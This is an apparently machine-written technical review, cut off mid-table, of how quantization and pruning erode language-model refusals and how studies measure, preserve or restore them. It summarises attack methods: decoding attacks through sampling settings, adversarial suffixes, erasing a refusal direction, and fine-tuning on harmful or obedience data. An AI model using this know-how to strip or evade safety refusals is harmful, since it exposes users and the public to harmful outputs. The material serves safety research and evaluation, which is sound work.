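# Keeping and Restoring Refusals in Quantized and Pruned Language Models

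## What do quantization and pruning change in a model, and why can refusals suffer?

Quantization and pruning are common ways to make a trained language model smaller and cheaper to run. Quantization stores the model's numbers in fewer bits by rounding each one to one of a small set of values. Pruning removes some of the numbers. Either way, the model people use differs slightly from the one its developer trained and tested, and it may stop refusing harmful requests. Researchers have proposed many methods for preserving refusals during compression or restoring them afterwards, and nearly all of these methods work on a few quantities inside the model.

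### Weights, activations and the KV cache

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which are billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. Most weights belong to large matrices. A layer multiplies a list of input numbers X by its weight matrix W and passes on the result, WX. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and the model computes them afresh for every text. Someone compressing a model can therefore inspect all its weights in advance but has to run text through it to see activations.

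The KV cache stores activations called keys and values. The attention part of each layer computes one key vector and one value vector for each token, and the model uses them when it processes later tokens. Serving software keeps these vectors in memory so that the model does not have to recompute them for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text.

The main reason to compress a model is to save memory. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, calculated that GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 326 GB at 16 bits each, more than any single graphics processor could hold at the time. They rounded OPT-175B, an open model of the same size, to 3 bits per weight, which shrank it to about 63 GB. With another 9 GB or so for the KV cache of a 2,048-token text, it fitted on one 80 GB processor instead of five. It also ran about 3.25 times faster, because the processor must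 read the weights from memory for every token it generates, and reading them takes longer than the arithmetic. Small devices gain even more. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 on a single embedded board with 64 GB of memory. According to Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command.

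### Rounding to a grid

Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, set out the standard scheme. The bit-width b fixes the number of grid points, 2^b, which is sixteen at 4 bits. The scale s is the distance between neighbouring points. The zero-point z is a whole number that shifts the grid so that zero falls exactly on a point. To store a value x, the quantizer computes

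q = clamp(round(x / s) + z, 0, 2^b − 1)

and saves only the integer q. The clamp forces anything beyond the ends of the grid back to the nearest end. When the model runs, the software recovers an approximation of the original value:

x̂ = s · (q − z)

For example, a 4-bit grid with a step of 0.1 and a zero-point of 8 covers the range from −0.8 to 0.7. The weight 0.37 is stored as round(3.7) + 8 = 12, which converts back to 0.1 · (12 − 8) = 0.4. The error is 0.03, and it can never exceed 0.05 for a weight inside the range.

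Many weights share one scale, so a single outlier can make the rounding coarser for all of them. Lin and colleagues set the step at 4 bits to the largest absolute value in the group divided by 8. If the largest weight is −0.8, the step is 0.1, as above. If the group also contains an outlier of −8.0, the step becomes 1.0, and every weight between −0.5 and 0.5, including 0.37, rounds to 0. The quantizer could instead keep the step at 0.1 and clamp the outlier to −0.8, but that one weight would then have an error of 7.2. Nagel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between rounding error and clipping error, and much of the work in quantization is managing it.

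One remedy is to give each row of a matrix, or each short run of weights, its own scale, so that an outlier reduces precision only for the weights that share its scale. The extra scales take up space. In Kaya's 4-bit builds, storage rises to 4.5 bits per weight with groups of 64 weights and to 5 bits with groups of 32.

Activations can be quantized with the same formula. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, while W4A4 means 4 bits for each. Activations are harder to round this coarsely than weights because their outliers are extreme. Dettmers and colleagues found that a few activation features in large models are about 100 times larger than typical ones, and *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from this finding. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports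 that plain W4A4 rounding raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.2 to 118. Methods that first multiply the weights by a matrix T and the activations by its inverse kept perplexity between 8.3 and 9.2. This multiplication spreads out the outliers without changing the product of weights and activations before rounding.

### Rounding after training or during it

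Post-training quantization (PTQ) quickly compresses a finished model without further training. GPTQ, a PTQ method by Frantar and colleagues, takes about four hours on one processor for a model with 175 billion weights.

Quantization-aware training (QAT) trains or fine-tunes the model with rounded weights in the forward pass, so the model learns to predict well despite the rounding. Training relies on gradients, but the rounding function is a staircase whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so no gradient passes through it. The usual fix is the straight-through estimator, which sets the slope of the rounding step to 1 everywhere during training (*A2Q*, 2023). At low bit-widths, QAT usually comes closer to the original accuracy than quantizing after training does, but it takes far more compute. The model also learns from the text used in QAT, so refusals can shift because of the training data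 as well as the rounding.

### What the calibration set decides

Most PTQ and pruning methods use a calibration set, a small sample of text that they run through the model to see which activations occur. GPTQ uses 128 random stretches of web pages, each 2,048 tokens long, from a public collection called C4. Wee and colleagues use 128 samples of Wikipedia text. From such a sample a method records the inputs X that reach each layer, and then looks for compressed weights Ŵ that make this quantity small:

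‖WX − ŴX‖²

This is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original and compressed layers' outputs, summed over the calibration text. If the activations are rounded too, the second term uses the rounded X.

GPTQ reduces this error by rounding a weight matrix one column at a time and, after each column, adjusting the weights not yet rounded to offset the error. If two inputs always take the same value, rounding the first weight up from 0.37 to 0.40 does no harm as long as the second weight drops by 0.03. Real inputs are only partly correlated, and GPTQ estimates the correlations from the calibration text. Quantizing OPT-175B to 4 bits with GPTQ raised perplexity from 8.34 to 8.37, while plain rounding raised it to 10.54.

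AWQ is based on the observation that a small fraction of the weights matters far more than the rest and can be identified from the activations. At 3 bits, plain rounding raised the perplexity of a 6.7-billion-parameter model from 10.9 to 23.5. When Lin and colleagues kept the 1% of weight channels with the largest activations at 16 bits, perplexity fell to 11.4. Choosing the channels with the largest weights instead barely helped. Mixing two precisions in one matrix is awkward for hardware, so AWQ rounds all the weights and protects the important channels by scaling. It multiplies their weights by a factor above 1 before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. The rounding step stays the same as long as the group's largest weight does, so the relative error on the enlarged weights shrinks. AWQ chooses the factors through a quick search for the smallest output error on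 the calibration set.

AWQ needs only the average size of each activation channel, so it depends less than GPTQ on the choice of calibration text. It does still use such text, although *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a method with no assisting dataset. In that paper's comparison, the label goes with the absence of fine-tuning.

Pruning rules face a similar choice. The oldest approach deletes the smallest weights, which works poorly if a small weight happens to multiply a very large input. Wanda, the rule that Sun and colleagues proposed, scores each weight by its absolute value times the norm (the overall size) of its input across the calibration text:

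score = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the norm of its input. A weight of 0.2 on an input of norm 10 scores 2, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of norm 1 scores 0.5, so Wanda deletes the larger weight first. It removes the lowest-scoring fraction of weights in every row and leaves the rest unchanged. The squared score equals the reconstruction error that deleting that one weight would cause, so Wanda belongs to the same family as GPTQ even though it solves no optimization problem. With half the weights removed (50% sparsity), LLaMA-7B's average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% under Wanda, and to 46.9% when the smallest weights were deleted instead. A 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 lost almost no accuracy under Wanda.

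### Where refusals come from

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and a refusal is only one of many possible continuations. The model learns to refuse consistently in later training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. If the examples and comparisons include harmful requests and favor refusing them, the model learns to refuse.

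Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets a similar result without the reward model or the reinforcement learning. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, it minimizes

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability that a frozen reference copy gives to it, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer, y_w, gains probability relative to the rejected answer, y_l, with both gains measured against the reference. β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. To teach refusal, y_w is a refusal and y_l is a harmful answer to the same request. DPO suits repair because it needs only such pairs and a reference model.

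Updating all of a model's weights takes a lot of compute and memory, so repairs often train a low-rank adapter instead. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains only a correction BA, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. After training, one can normally add BA into W₀ and run the model at its original speed. If W₀ is quantized, however, the sum no longer lies on the quantization grid, so the adapter must either stay separate at higher precision or be rounded too.

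Refusal can also be detected in a model's activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The difference is the refusal direction. Erasing this component from the activations at every layer made chat models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven sets of refusals and finds that different kinds of refusal have different directions, although steering a model along any of them has much the same effect.

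### The mismatch

The reconstruction error contains no term for refusing. A compressed layer that matched the original on every input would keep every refusal, but an exact match is impossible at 4 bits. The method keeps the remaining error small on inputs like those in the calibration text, and web pages and encyclopedia articles contain few harmful requests followed by a refusal. A change that damaged refusals but left ordinary prose intact would therefore add little to the total error. Wee and colleagues conclude that reconstruction error gives no signal against such a change. This is a little too strong, because refusals and ordinary text use the same weights, so preserving ordinary text also partly, if incidentally, protects refusals.

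Refusals may also be unusually sensitive to small errors in the weights. Kaya points to earlier research showing that refusing is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. If "I can't" and "Sure" are almost equally likely as openings, a small error can swap them, and the rest of the answer follows from the opening. Perplexity would hardly change, because it is averaged over thousands of tokens. One of Kaya's experiments is consistent with this explanation. Adding half of the 4-bit rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B changed its predictions on harmless replies by an amount that a perplexity check would probably miss, but the share of jailbreak prompts it complied with changed by 5.8 percentage points.

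With the full rounding error applied, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 10.3 points fewer jailbreak prompts than the original, and it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to comply when Kaya forced the opening words of a compliant reply, and Qwen3-4B showed no significant change. Kaya then scrambled the rounding errors of the two models that had shifted, or replaced them with random noise of the same size. The average effect was close to zero, so the shifts depended on the particular pattern of errors and not on their size alone. The evidence is thin in places. Kaya tested three small models, with six random patterns for each of the two that shifted, and for Llama the scrambled errors alone produced about half of the real shift. The results are still evidence against the idea that any rounding weakens refusals.

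Other comparisons are also mixed. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) found that some quantized models refused far less often even though their quality scores stayed stable, while others barely changed. The literature review in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls the results for PTQ inconclusive. These results are a good reason to build methods that protect refusals and to test every compressed model, but they do not show that a given model will lose its refusals.

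The refusal direction can survive compression. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) could still switch refusals on and off with a single direction in every compressed model they tested, although in most of the pruned models it appeared at a different layer or token position. In Kadadekar's quantized models, the direction stayed almost parallel to the original even where refusals had dropped sharply, so an intact direction is poor evidence that a model still refuses.

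### Where one can intervene

The earliest chance to protect refusals is before release, when the developer can train the full-precision model so that its refusals withstand later changes, which is called hardening. This requires no effort from whoever later makes the 4-bit copy, but the developer must prepare for compression methods that other people will choose.

Whoever compresses a model can try to preserve refusals by adding harmful requests to the calibration set or a safety term to the objective. They can also store at higher precision the weights that matter most for refusing, or train the model with rounding switched on and include refusals in the training data.

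After compression, a short round of training or editing can restore lost refusals. Chen and colleagues do this with DPO, using the original model as a guide and changing only the weights they identify as safety-critical. Wee and colleagues object that patching needs extra curated data and leaves the faulty objective in place, so they prefer to act during compression. However, patching has the practical advantage of working on a model that someone else has already quantized.

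The last chance comes while the model runs. Software that skips some parts of the model to save computation can check each batch of requests for harmful prompts and, when it finds them, keep the parts that are most active on such prompts.

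## How is lost refusal measured, and when does it count as recovered?

Judging a repair requires comparing three versions of a model: the full-precision original, the compressed copy and the repaired copy. All three must get the same requests under the same conditions, and a person or program must decide which replies count as refusals. Studies handle both steps differently, and these differences can affect the results more than the repair does.

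### Four rates

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Despite the name, researchers often just ask the model directly, without using an attack to get around its refusals. Many studies use AdvBench, a list of 520 short harmful instructions. A model that answers 26 of them has an ASR of 5%.

ASR is a net figure. A compressed model may answer some requests that the original refused and refuse others that the original answered, and the two changes offset each other. The refusal flip rate counts only the lost refusals:

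refusal flip rate = (requests the original refuses and the compressed model answers) / (requests the original refuses)

Suppose the original model refuses 600 of 1,000 requests, and the compressed model answers 90 of those 600 but refuses 80 that the original answered. The ASR rises only from 40% to 41%, but the flip rate is 15%. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) applied the flip rate to models with a quantized KV cache. Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache lost 15.2% of its refusals on AdvBench, although its perplexity rose by only 3%.

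The flip rate has the opposite weakness, because it rises with any disturbance, even one that favours neither refusal nor compliance. Kaya checked this with 8-bit copies of three small models, whose predictions on ordinary text had barely changed. Kaya prefilled the opening words of a compliant reply, which leaves many replies close to the line between refusing and complying. Between 3% and 10% of the replies changed label, yet the overall rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, which was not significant. Running the original weights twice gave identical text, so the label changes came from the tiny rounding errors in the 8-bit copies. A flip rate of several percent is therefore weak evidence of lost refusal unless clearly more replies flip from refusing to complying than the reverse.

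Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. The usual test is XSTest, which includes 250 safe requests, many of them worded to sound unsafe.

The recovery share puts three ASRs together:

recovery share = (ASR compressed − ASR repaired) / (ASR compressed − ASR original)

If the original model has an ASR of 5%, the compressed copy 25% and the repaired copy 10%, the repair has recovered 15 of the 20 points lost, or 75%. A share above 100% means that the repaired model answers fewer harmful requests than the original, which may be over-refusal. The measure is unreliable when the loss is small. If compression raised the ASR from 5% to 7%, an error of two points in the last measurement could make a complete repair look useless. If compression lowered the ASR, the measure doesn't apply because there is no loss to recover.

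### Deciding what counts as a refusal

A keyword judge searches each reply for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every reply without one as an answer. It is easy to run, but it detects wording rather than refusal itself. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared such a judge with human labels on replies from eight chat models, all with fewer than two billion parameters. The judge looked for 30 phrases in the first 200 characters and found only a third of the refusals. One model family wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe that the phrase list lacked, and other refusals began after a long preamble. Fixing both faults raised the share found to 80%. These rates exaggerate the problem because the labelled sample was deliberately weighted towards hard cases. Across all the AdvBench replies, the faulty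 version flagged 91% as many refusals as the corrected one.

A classifier judge is a language model that reads the request and the reply and assigns a label. Some classifiers label refusals and others label harmful content, and the two kinds disagree about a reply that neither refuses nor helps. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, gives both labels. In the sample, it found 95% of the refusals and 82% of the harmful replies. Llama Guard 3, with one billion parameters, found 56% of the harmful replies.

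These differences affect the estimated loss. Pooled over the eight models, the corrected keyword judge measured a 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4 bits. Abbas and colleagues used the human labels to split this drop into 2.6 points of harmful answers, 1.0 point of replies that were neither refusals nor harmful, and 1.1 points of refusals that the judge had missed. The split depends on the labels, and the two annotators agreed only modestly before they resolved their disagreements. It also assumes that similar-looking replies are equally likely to be harmful at both precisions. If that likelihood were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits, the rise in harmful answers would disappear, and the sample was too small to rule this out.

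Their formula for judge error also shows when a recovery share is trustworthy. Let π be the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the judge detects, and c the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. The measured refusal rate is

m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

If s and c are the same for two models, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by (s + c − 1). This factor cancels out of the recovery share because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Even a mediocre judge can therefore give the right share, as long as its error rates are the same on all three models. Repairing a model by training can change those rates. A model trained on refusals that begin "I cannot" will probably use that opening more often, and a keyword judge will then detect a larger share of its refusals than it did for the compressed copy, making the measured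 recovery share too high.

Multiple-choice safety tests measure whether a model picks a safe answer over the alternatives. A model can do that and still comply when a user asks for something harmful. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* reports results on one such test, SafetyBench, where the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability and it never writes a reply. The paper therefore also reports an ASR on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 instructions that a model should refuse, with a classifier labelling the generated replies.

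Multiple-choice scores also depend heavily on the scoring rule. Abbas and colleagues scored one 4-bit model on 2,000 questions that each pair a correct answer with a made-up one. Quantization appeared to raise its accuracy by 9.8 points when they scored each answer's text separately and averaged over its length, but to lower it by 13.6 points when they listed the answers as A and B and scored the letter. The results differ partly because quantization changes how strongly a model prefers whichever option comes first. A recovery share for refusals has to be calculated from replies the model has written, not from multiple-choice scores.

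### Matching the baseline

Chen and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, compressed to 4 bits with AWQ, using what they call a decoding attack, which changes how the software draws each next token. Temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less probable, top-k limits the draw to the k most likely tokens, and top-p limits it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. The highest attack success rate (ASR), 42.4%, came at top-p 0.7.

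The paper compares that figure, 42.4%, with an ASR of 0.3% for the full-precision model, but the 0.3% was measured with ordinary sampling. At top-p 0.7, the full-precision model has an ASR of 25.1%. The change in sampling therefore accounts for 24.8 points of the 42.1-point difference, and quantization for 17.3.

The repaired model scored 25.0% under the same sampling, so it recovered 17.4 of the 17.3 points lost, which is full recovery. This version of the repair kept the weights scored as safety-critical at 16 bits and skipped the full method's DPO training. Measured against the wrong baseline of 0.3%, the damage would look worse and the same repair would seem to recover only 41%. If instead the compressed model faced the decoding attack and the repaired one did not, the repair would look better than it was, because most of the apparent recovery would come from the difference in sampling.

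The paper gives ASRs for six sampling settings, from which the loss and the recovery share follow:

| Sampling | Original | 4-bit AWQ | Repaired | Loss (points) | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 37.1% | 30.6% | 7.3 | 89% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 30.3% | 25.7% | 4.5 | 102% |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1% | 38.2% | 26.4% | 12.1 | 98% |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2% | 35.0% | 18.4% | 16.8 | 99% |
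| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5% | 35.5% | 23.8% | 13.0 | 90% |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 42.4% | 25.0% | 17.3 | 101% |

The repair looks good in every row, but the size of the loss varies almost fourfold. Chen and colleagues also mix settings when they compare 42.4% with the 29.8% baseline for temperature 0.95, since their table gives the AWQ model 37.1% at that temperature. They report no confidence intervals, which matter most where the loss is small. At temperature 0.7, a repaired ASR 1.5 points higher would cut the recovery share from 102% to 69%.

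The choice of judge made little difference in this case. A string-matching judge gave the 4-bit model 42.4%, and a classifier trained to recognise harmful replies gave it 41.5%.

### Is there a loss to repair?

Kadadekar looked for compressed models that pass a quality check but refuse much less. The study covers 45 compressed copies of six models, the largest with about seven billion parameters. Eleven were 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ, and the rest were in GGUF, a file format common on personal computers. Kadadekar called a copy a "hidden danger" if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine copies met this definition, seven of them AWQ or GPTQ. In the worst case, GPTQ cut the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B by 68 points while a text-similarity score used to measure quality rose by 8 points.

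Here too, the exact losses depend on the judge. A judge model recorded a fall of at most 51 points for any GPTQ copy. One of the nine hidden dangers was a 3-bit GGUF copy that lost 13.6 points on the main measure, but the judge model found no change above 8.2 points in any copy at that level, which is below the study's cut-off. Changes in wording may explain part of the gap, since the copies that lost the most refusals also tended to open their refusals in more varied ways. Kadadekar had a second judge model relabel 11,470 replies. It agreed with the first on 89.9% of them and left all nine cases in the same category, but no human checked the labels. These doubts could explain away a loss of 12 points, but not one of 50 or more. There was also often little to repair, as at the popular 4-bit GGUF level Q4_K_M, where the judge model found no change in refusals above 2.7 points.

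Kaya's comparison of real rounding errors with scrambled and random ones is relevant to whether a recovery share measured on one 4-bit copy applies to another. In one test, 562 harmful requests came with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply filled in, and 4-bit rounding raised Qwen2.5-3B's share of harmful replies from 18.0% to 24.2%. In the other, the model began its own replies to 400 jailbreak prompts, and rounding lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance from 45.0% to 34.8%.

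The scrambled copies had the real errors shuffled within each group of 64 weights, and Kaya added a copy of each model with every error reversed in sign:

| Change from the original (points) | Qwen2.5-3B, opening filled in | Llama-3.2-3B, free opening |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Six shuffled or random copies, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Reversed errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |

Neither reversed copy differed significantly from its original, but both shifted in the opposite direction to the real one, and doubling the real errors enlarged the shift in both models. Other 4-bit methods make different errors and had different effects. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not in Llama-3.2-3B, and Q4_K_M reproduced neither. A recovery share measured on one 4-bit copy may therefore not hold for another copy of the same model.

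The individual random copies of Llama-3.2-3B ranged from 7.3 points less compliant to 6.5 points more. A repair also changes the weights, so if it lowers the ASR by five points, a random change might have done the same. Testing a few random changes as large as the repair can check for this.

The size of a shift is less certain than its direction. For Qwen2.5-3B, the increase was 19.4 points by Kaya's own labels (95% interval 6 to 33) but 6.2 by the judge model's. Most replies hit the 128-token limit, and the judge model often passed replies that were cut off just as they began to comply.

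A model's refusals may not weaken at the same rate as its other abilities. In *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026), Qwen3-4B quantized to 4 bits followed instructions almost as well as the original (82.3% against 83.3%) but went along with deceptive requests more often (53.7% against 42.7%). The evidence that it refused less often is weaker. It fulfilled 19.0% of harmful requests, up from 14.7%, but this is a difference of 13 requests out of 300 in a single run, reported without confidence intervals. A 4-bit copy made with AWQ fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original.

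### Broken output, lost ability and over-refusal

A badly damaged model may write nonsense, and the ASR then depends on how the judge scores it. A keyword judge counts nonsense as an answer because it contains no refusal phrase, while a classifier that looks for harmful content counts it as safe. A repair could therefore appear to work under the keyword judge because it made garbled replies readable, or under the classifier because it garbled harmful ones.

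In Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit rounding raised the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 56.7% to 77.6%, an increase of 94 replies out of 450. But Agnihotri and colleagues also found that the share of incoherent replies rose from 3% to 42%, or 189 replies. They called a reply incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. Incoherent replies miscounted as fulfilled requests could therefore account for the whole increase. Kaya's judge model had a separate label for incoherent replies, and reporting their share for all three versions of a model would settle such cases.

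A general-ability test can catch subtler damage if the model has to write something. The 4-bit Qwen3-1.7B solved 9% of a set of programming problems, down from 41%, yet its score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose by 3 points. Chen and colleagues used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's written answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 6.65 originally, 6.51 after AWQ quantization and 6.52 after the repair. The repair did no visible harm to general ability, but it did not restore what was lost in quantization.

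Over-refusal needs its own test because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero and a recovery share of at least 100%. Averaging over several models can hide over-refusal. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, the average refusal rate on safe XSTest requests rose only from 18.6% to 19.1% at 4 bits, but the rate for Qwen2.5-0.5B rose by 22.4 points and the rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B fell by 15.2 points.

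The harmless requests should also resemble the harmful ones in the ASR test. Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B refused XSTest's safe requests about as often as the original did, but its refusal rate on harmless requests written like jailbreaks rose from 9.5% to 15.2%. Testing on XSTest alone would not have revealed the change. A compressed model can also refuse more safe requests while refusing fewer unsafe ones. Xu and colleagues found that Yi-9B with a 2-bit KV cache refused 85% of safe requests, up from 2%, while it answered more than half of the unsafe ones it had previously refused. Chen and colleagues report no over-refusal test for their repaired Llama-2 model, so some of its recovery may have come from refusing more requests of every kind.

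## Does it help to put harmful prompts into the calibration data?

Putting harmful prompts into the calibration data probably helps with pruning, provided the prompts come with refusals. When Chhabra and Khalili calibrated a pruning method on harmful requests and refusals, the pruned models withstood attacks better than copies calibrated on ordinary instructions. It is still unclear whether this works for GPTQ or AWQ. The danger comes from training on harmful prompts with harmful answers, which can destroy a model's refusals. Papers often use "calibration data" both for text that a method trains on and for text that it only uses to take measurements, so these results are easy to mix up.

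### Measuring the text or training on it

GPTQ, AWQ and Wanda use calibration text only to keep each layer's output close to the original. A harmful answer in the calibration set therefore only changes which inputs count most when the method decides what to round or delete, and doesn't teach the model to give harmful answers.

Suppose two weights are in the same row of a matrix. The first is 0.3, and its input has a norm of 1 on everyday text and 5 on harmful requests. The second is 0.5, and its input has a norm of 2 on both. On everyday text, Wanda scores them 0.3 and 1.0, so it deletes the first one sooner. On harmful requests, the scores are 1.5 and 1.0, so it deletes the second one sooner. If the same amount of text is split evenly between the two kinds, the first input's norm is √((1² + 5²)/2), or about 3.6, and the first weight scores 1.08, still above the second's 1.0. Because the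 norm squares activations before adding them up, a modest share of harmful requests can protect a weight whose input is much larger on them.

Adding refusals to the requests adds the activations that occur while the model is refusing. It doesn't change the activations on the requests themselves, because the model processes each token using only the tokens before it. If refusing depends mainly on the first few words of a reply, the requests alone may capture much of what matters, and long refusals could dilute it. Adding compliant answers instead would make the method favour the weights that are active while the model continues harmful text. That might leave less precision for refusing, but it doesn't train the model to comply.

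Unlike calibration, fine-tuning on pairs of requests and replies minimizes −log p(reply | request), which makes the given reply more likely. Fine-tuning on harmful requests therefore trains the model to refuse or to comply, depending on whether the replies are refusals or compliant answers.

| Text in the set | If the method only measures activations | If the method also trains on the text |
|---|---|---|
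| Harmful requests alone | Favours weights active while the model reads such requests | Gives no example of how to reply |
| Harmful requests with refusals | Also favours weights active while it refuses | Makes refusing more likely |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | Also favours weights active while it writes harmful text | Makes complying more likely |

### Pruning with refusals as calibration text

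Chhabra and Khalili tested refusals as calibration text for Wanda. They set aside 100 of AdvBench's 520 instructions for testing and gave the other 420 to Llama-2-7B-Chat, keeping each request and reply if the model refused. For comparison, they used Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, after removing anything related to safety. They pruned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 50% sparsity with each set, so the refusals used to calibrate Llama-3 came from Llama-2.

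The tests included plain requests, requests with an adversarial suffix (a string of characters optimized to make a model comply), and a decoding attack. The plain requests had no chat template (the markers that normally surround a user's message), and the decoding attack was run both with and without one.

| Model and test | Original ASR | Pruned with Alpaca | Pruned with refusals | Loss avoided (points) |
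|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, plain request | 16% | 17% | 17% | 0 of 1 |
| Llama-2, adversarial suffix | 9% | 24% | 13% | 11 of 15 |
| Llama-2, decoding attack with template | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0% | 2.2 of 1.6 |
| Llama-2, decoding attack without template | 27% | 31.6% | 26% | 5.6 of 4.6 |
| Llama-3, plain request | 1% | 4% | 1% | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3, adversarial suffix | 1% | 13% | 4% | 9 of 12 |
| Llama-3, decoding attack with template | 5.4% | 11.2% | 7.0% | 4.2 of 5.8 |
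| Llama-3, decoding attack without template | 4.6% | 12.0% | 7.6% | 4.4 of 7.4 |

Calibrating on refusals gave a lower ASR than calibrating on Alpaca in seven of the eight rows. The clearest results are for adversarial suffixes, where pruning did the most damage and the refusals prevented about three quarters of it in both models. On plain requests, pruning did almost no damage for the refusals to prevent. Even for adversarial suffixes the evidence is modest, because the differences between the two calibration sets, 11 points for Llama-2 and 9 for Llama-3, barely exceed the 95% margins of error, which are about 11 and 8 points if each rate describes 100 independent replies.

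For Llama-2, using activations often mattered more than the choice of calibration text. Deleting the smallest weights, which needs no calibration set, raised the ASR on plain requests to 60%, compared with 17% for Wanda with either set. Under the suffix attack, the choice of text mattered as much as using activations. The ASR was 35% without calibration, 24% with Alpaca and 13% with refusals.

The test also favoured the calibration set that contained refusals. The calibration and test requests came from the same list, so the benefit may be smaller for other kinds of harmful request. Alpaca without its safety-related items is a weaker baseline than a general set would be, and Chhabra and Khalili didn't include the web text that Wanda normally uses. A keyword judge scored the replies, so calibrating on stock refusals may have preserved their wording as well as the tendency to refuse. Chhabra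 and Khalili also didn't test calibration on harmful requests alone, so it is unclear whether adding the refusals helped.

Models pruned with refusals had slightly less general ability than those pruned with Alpaca. Averaged over five multiple-choice tasks, Llama-2 scored 59.5% with refusals and 61.2% with Alpaca, while Llama-3 scored 61.4% and 61.7%. The largest drop was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where Llama-2 scored 36.0% instead of 40.5%. Chhabra and Khalili report no comparison on harmless requests that sound harmful, so over-refusal could account for some of the safety gain.

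The refusal direction moved further in the safer pruned copies, which fits poorly with Chhabra and Khalili's explanation that pruned models become less safe because this direction moves. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions, which is 1 when they are parallel, was 0.35 for Llama-2 calibrated with refusals and 0.54 for Llama-2 calibrated with Alpaca. For Llama-3 the values were 0.73 and 0.90. Part of the difference may arise because the directions selected for the refusal-calibrated copies were at different layers from those in the original models. Still, the size of the move didn't predict which pruned copy would refuse more reliably. Chhabra and Khalili also propose a separate repair, AIRD, which edits the pruned weights using the original direction.

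### Training on the answers

Chen and colleagues compared three sets of text, each with ten examples, in methods that include fine-tuning. AQLM is a post-training method with a fine-tuning step, LLM-QAT trains all the weights with rounding switched on, and QLoRA trains a low-rank adapter on a quantized model. The benign set contained ordinary conversations from UltraChat. The obedience set paired instructions described as free of explicit toxicity with replies that encourage the model to obey. The harmful set paired AdvBench instructions with harmful answers.

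The table below shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat at 4 bits. For the last row, Chen and colleagues instead trained the full-precision model on the same kinds of examples, without quantizing it.

| Method | Benign set | Obedience set | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |
| Full precision, training only | not reported | 68.2% | 50.0% |

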